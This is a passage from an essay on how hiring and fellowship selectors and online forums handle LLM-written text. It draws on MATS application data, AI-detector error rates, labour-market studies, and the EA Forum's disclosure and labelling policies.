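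MATS ran into this problem with a test of research taste, in which 393 applicants assessed a fictional research direction. MATS marked 24 of them as cheats for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by the 55 people in the top tier, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. But mentors put only 3 of the 24 on their ranked lists, compared with 26 of the 55. Nanda avoids part of this problem by recommending LLMs to everyone, so nobody gains an advantage by breaking a rule.

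In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how a market changes when writing becomes easy. They had an LLM score how well the short proposals that programmers send with their bids on Freelancer.com engaged with the job post. Before ChatGPT, raising this score by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as cutting their price by $26. Tailored proposals took more effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the work got done.

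Even before LLMs, employers don't seem to have valued polish. A combined score for clear English, professional tone and mentions of relevant skills and experience made no measurable difference to their choices. When applicants began using LLMs, employers lost evidence that the applicant had read the post and thought about it.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case. The proposals were also short, averaging only 89 words before ChatGPT and taking about a minute and a half of work. A write-up of a 12-hour project contains results, which are harder to fake than interest in a job, though an AI agent can produce some results too.

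In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the April 2023 launch of an AI writing tool on the same site. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who did their own tailoring got less credit for it. Employers gave more weight to work history instead, which would hurt the newcomers Nanda hopes to find.

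A given worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on the AI's draft. This fits Nanda's advice to revise, although workers may have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them.

Judging by reading also depends on the reader. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at a US master's programme to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified as human about a third of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them.

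Nanda rejects slop, not all AI-written text, so a good write-up could still be accepted even if it is wrongly suspected of being AI-written. But a selector who has learned to associate a style with laziness may find it hard to read that style without assuming the writer was lazy.

### Allowing LLMs if authors disclose them

Disclosure looks like a fair compromise, because authors can use LLMs and readers know when they have. One selector let applicants polish their writing with an LLM if they said so, since a ban seemed hard to enforce. The selector then read more than 100 applications in a week, and almost all of the applicants had used Claude.

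The selector had not minded Claude's style until they saw the same enthusiasm and the same weighty-sounding distinctions in one application after another. They then began to read such phrases as noise, and almost as deception. They later said it had been a mistake to allow LLMs for writing. They would now warn applicants that an LLM waters down their thoughts and makes them sound like dozens of other candidates.

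Nothing suggests that these applicants lied about their LLM use, but their disclosures didn't help, because a selector can't use a statement that nearly everyone makes to choose between applicants. Tom MacWright, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had a similar reaction to job applications with LLM-written portfolios and code. MacWright learned nothing from them about the applicants except which tools they used.

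Someone replied that style had never had much to do with content, and that selectors should now focus on content. They suggested having another LLM rewrite every application in the selector's preferred style. The selector was interested but worried about reading each candidate through two LLMs instead of one.

The reply is right about what matters, but probably too optimistic about readers, given how the admissions officers treated essays they suspected of being AI-written. A second LLM can't restore a detail that the first one removed. The same person's easier idea was to publish instructions on what information an application should contain and what to put first, which helps applicants with or without an LLM.

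From May 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, required disclosure at the top of posts. Besides the writers who overstated their editing, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) describes others who added notices they didn't need, because they had used an LLM only for research or not at all. Readers complained about having to read past these notices.

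Owen Cotton-Barratt, a commenter, pointed out that a notice in that position looks like a warning, so authors might choose a worse way of writing to avoid it. Toby Tremlett replied that part of the aim had been to make using AI for final drafting slightly less appealing, and that he expected this to make posts worse only rarely.

### Banning LLM text

MATS bans LLM-written applications, monitors for LLM use, and may disqualify people who break the ban. A ban is simple to state, and it spares applicants from guessing how much help a particular mentor will tolerate.

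If others ignore the rule, though, honest applicants are at a disadvantage. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but the admissions office didn't screen for its use. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written.

AI improved the essays, but in the 2023 and 2024 rounds each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other details about the applicant. Some of that drop may reflect differences the researchers couldn't measure. If the officers' suspicions explain the rest, the ban had some effect, but which applicants it hurt depended on who happened to read their essays.

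### What happened to flagged applicants at MATS

MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports the results. It is one of 31 analyses in *MATS fellow selection*, dated 10 May 2026. The collection names no author, but it very probably comes from MATS or someone working for it, because it uses MATS's internal records and gives advice for MATS's next round. It recommends a more explicit policy on AI use, which suggests that any rule in force that summer was vaguer than the autumn ban.

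Pangram scored text from 2,104 applicants, and 772 of them (37%) had at least one answer with a score of 0.9 or more, where 1 means high confidence that AI wrote it. The share of answers scoring that high ranged from 7% on one writing sample to 51% on a technical governance question.

On the question that most people answered, mentors ranked 9.7% of the 1,546 applicants with a score of zero (about 150 people) and 5.1% of the 430 with a high score (22 people). Only one applicant had a score in between.

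The analysis also uses each applicant's highest Pangram score on any answer to predict who got ranked, and reports an AUC of 0.574. This means that if someone picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random and guessed that the one with the lower score was ranked, tossing a coin if the scores were equal, they would be right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A Pangram score is therefore a poor guide to any one person's chances, even though flagged applicants as a group did about half as well.

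*MATS fellow selection* acknowledges in its detailed analysis that it can't distinguish a penalty by mentors for AI text from the effect of weaker content, although it elsewhere describes the Pangram score as "being implicitly penalized".

Mentors didn't see most of these applications. An LLM screened the first stage, and LLM-graded rubrics largely decided the second. In that second stage, applicants with a high AI score averaged 1.47, compared with 1.69 for those with an AI score of zero. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was only 0.552. Some of the gap therefore seems to have arisen before mentors read the applications.

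The LLM graders may have found the flagged answers lacking in substance, or people with weaker records may have relied on LLMs more. Mentors may also have disliked the style of those who got through. Any combination of these would produce similar figures.

### How many honest applicants would Pangram flag?

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS published years before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged one as AI-written, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.11%.

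Other tests also found that Pangram raises few false flags. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the newer Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that, of the detectors tested, only Pangram could keep false flags to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. That test used about 2,000 human passages, including résumés, according to Chicago Booth.

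MATS scanned 5,004 separate texts, since most applicants answered several questions. If people had written every one of them without AI, Pangram would have flagged about this many:

| False flags per text | Where the rate comes from | Expected flags in 5,004 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Web pages, Pangram 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.02% | PNAS abstracts | 1 |
| 0.11% | Upper limit for the PNAS abstracts | 5 or 6 |
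| 0.5% | The cap used by Jabarian and Imas | 25 |

The number of applicants affected would be the same or smaller, because one person can be flagged twice. Even 25 is a small fraction of 772, so an LLM almost certainly wrote or reworked most of the text that Pangram flagged. These rates may be too low for application answers, which don't go through a journal's editing.

A more likely injustice involves applicants who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own text, a group MATS specifically warns about in its analysis. A ban on using LLMs to "write" doesn't clearly cover corrections, so these applicants could sincerely believe they followed the rule even when Pangram correctly detects that an LLM changed the wording.

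Pangram misses AI-written text much more often than it wrongly flags human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 LLMs reduce PNAS abstracts to their key points and then write them out again, which is similar to an applicant asking an LLM to write up some notes. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. They didn't test any Claude models, which nearly all of the selector's applicants used.

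MATS's 37% is therefore probably an underestimate, and an applicant's risk of getting caught depends partly on which LLM they chose. That risk can change suddenly with a new model. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The detectors did worst when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'.

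Some venues already reject work based on these scores. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS screened its 2026 position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 of them without review, 18.4% of that track's submissions. That implies the track received about 970 papers. Pangram would have wrongly flagged at most about one of them if its error rate was within the range for PNAS abstracts. Papers written with an LLM that Pangram misses would still have gone to reviewers.

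### Labelling posts automatically

The EA Forum stopped requiring authors to disclose AI use on 3 July 2026. It now scans every post with Pangram and shows either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had found Pangram very accurate when they used it to settle doubtful cases. They use broad bands so that small errors matter less, and they expect to leave some lightly AI-written posts unlabelled. Authors can dispute a label. Comments and short posts called quick takes get no label, though Tremlett and Francis would like authors to disclose AI use there.

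The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also didn't trust votes to deal with the problem, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, which readers discovered after they had already spent the time. Automatic labels require less work from authors than LessWrong's marked blocks, but they can't show which paragraphs an LLM wrote.

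Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft. This helps anyone worried about being wrongly flagged, but it also lets authors keep changing words until the label disappears, without improving the post.

Brad West, another commenter, objected to basing the label on who wrote the words rather than on whether the reasoning is sound. Someone can restate an LLM's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while someone who checked every claim and revised the text with an LLM many times gets one. Nick Laing replied that readers can vote down bad arguments but can't tell for themselves whose words they are reading, and he wants to know when he is talking to a person. Both concerns are reasonable, but a label addresses only Laing's.

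Labels suit forums because readers can decide what to skip. They would work badly on applications, because a selector who sees "Mostly AI-written" above an answer will probably mark it down, which makes the label an unannounced penalty.

### Choosing, and testing the choice

An editor whose readers want to know who wrote a text should probably label AI-written text. For someone choosing between applicants, Nanda's rule seems best if a later stage tests the applicants directly. Someone who has to choose mainly from the written application has a better case for a ban. The application form should then say whether grammar correction, translation and tidied dictation count as LLM writing.

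Testing applicants directly need not take long. In a blog post, yeedrag describes applying to several AI safety fellowships. After a first application, the ERA fellowship gave yeedrag 30 seconds to think about each question and five minutes to record an answer, followed by an hour-long interview. The whole ERA process took three and a half hours, compared with 22 for MATS. The Astra fellowship gave applicants five hours to investigate a topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. An applicant could still read out an LLM's answer in a recording, but would find that harder in a live interview.

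Anyone who uses a detector should also test it on their own kind of text:

1. **Count false flags.** Run it on applications or articles from before November 2022. If it flags none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit after zero errors is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.
2. **Count misses.** Have the LLMs that applicants actually use, including Claude, answer the same questions, and repeat this whenever a major new model comes out. Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested within weeks of their test.
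3. **Talk to the person.** Before disqualifying anyone, ask them to explain a flagged paragraph. Someone who had an LLM correct their own ideas should manage this easily.
4. **Look for a hidden penalty.** Take some human-written answers, have an LLM reword them without changing the content, and give each version to different graders. If the reworded answers score lower, the graders are marking down the style.

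MATS could run the fourth test on old applications, using both its LLM graders and its mentors. The results would help answer what MATS couldn't determine from its summer 2026 data.
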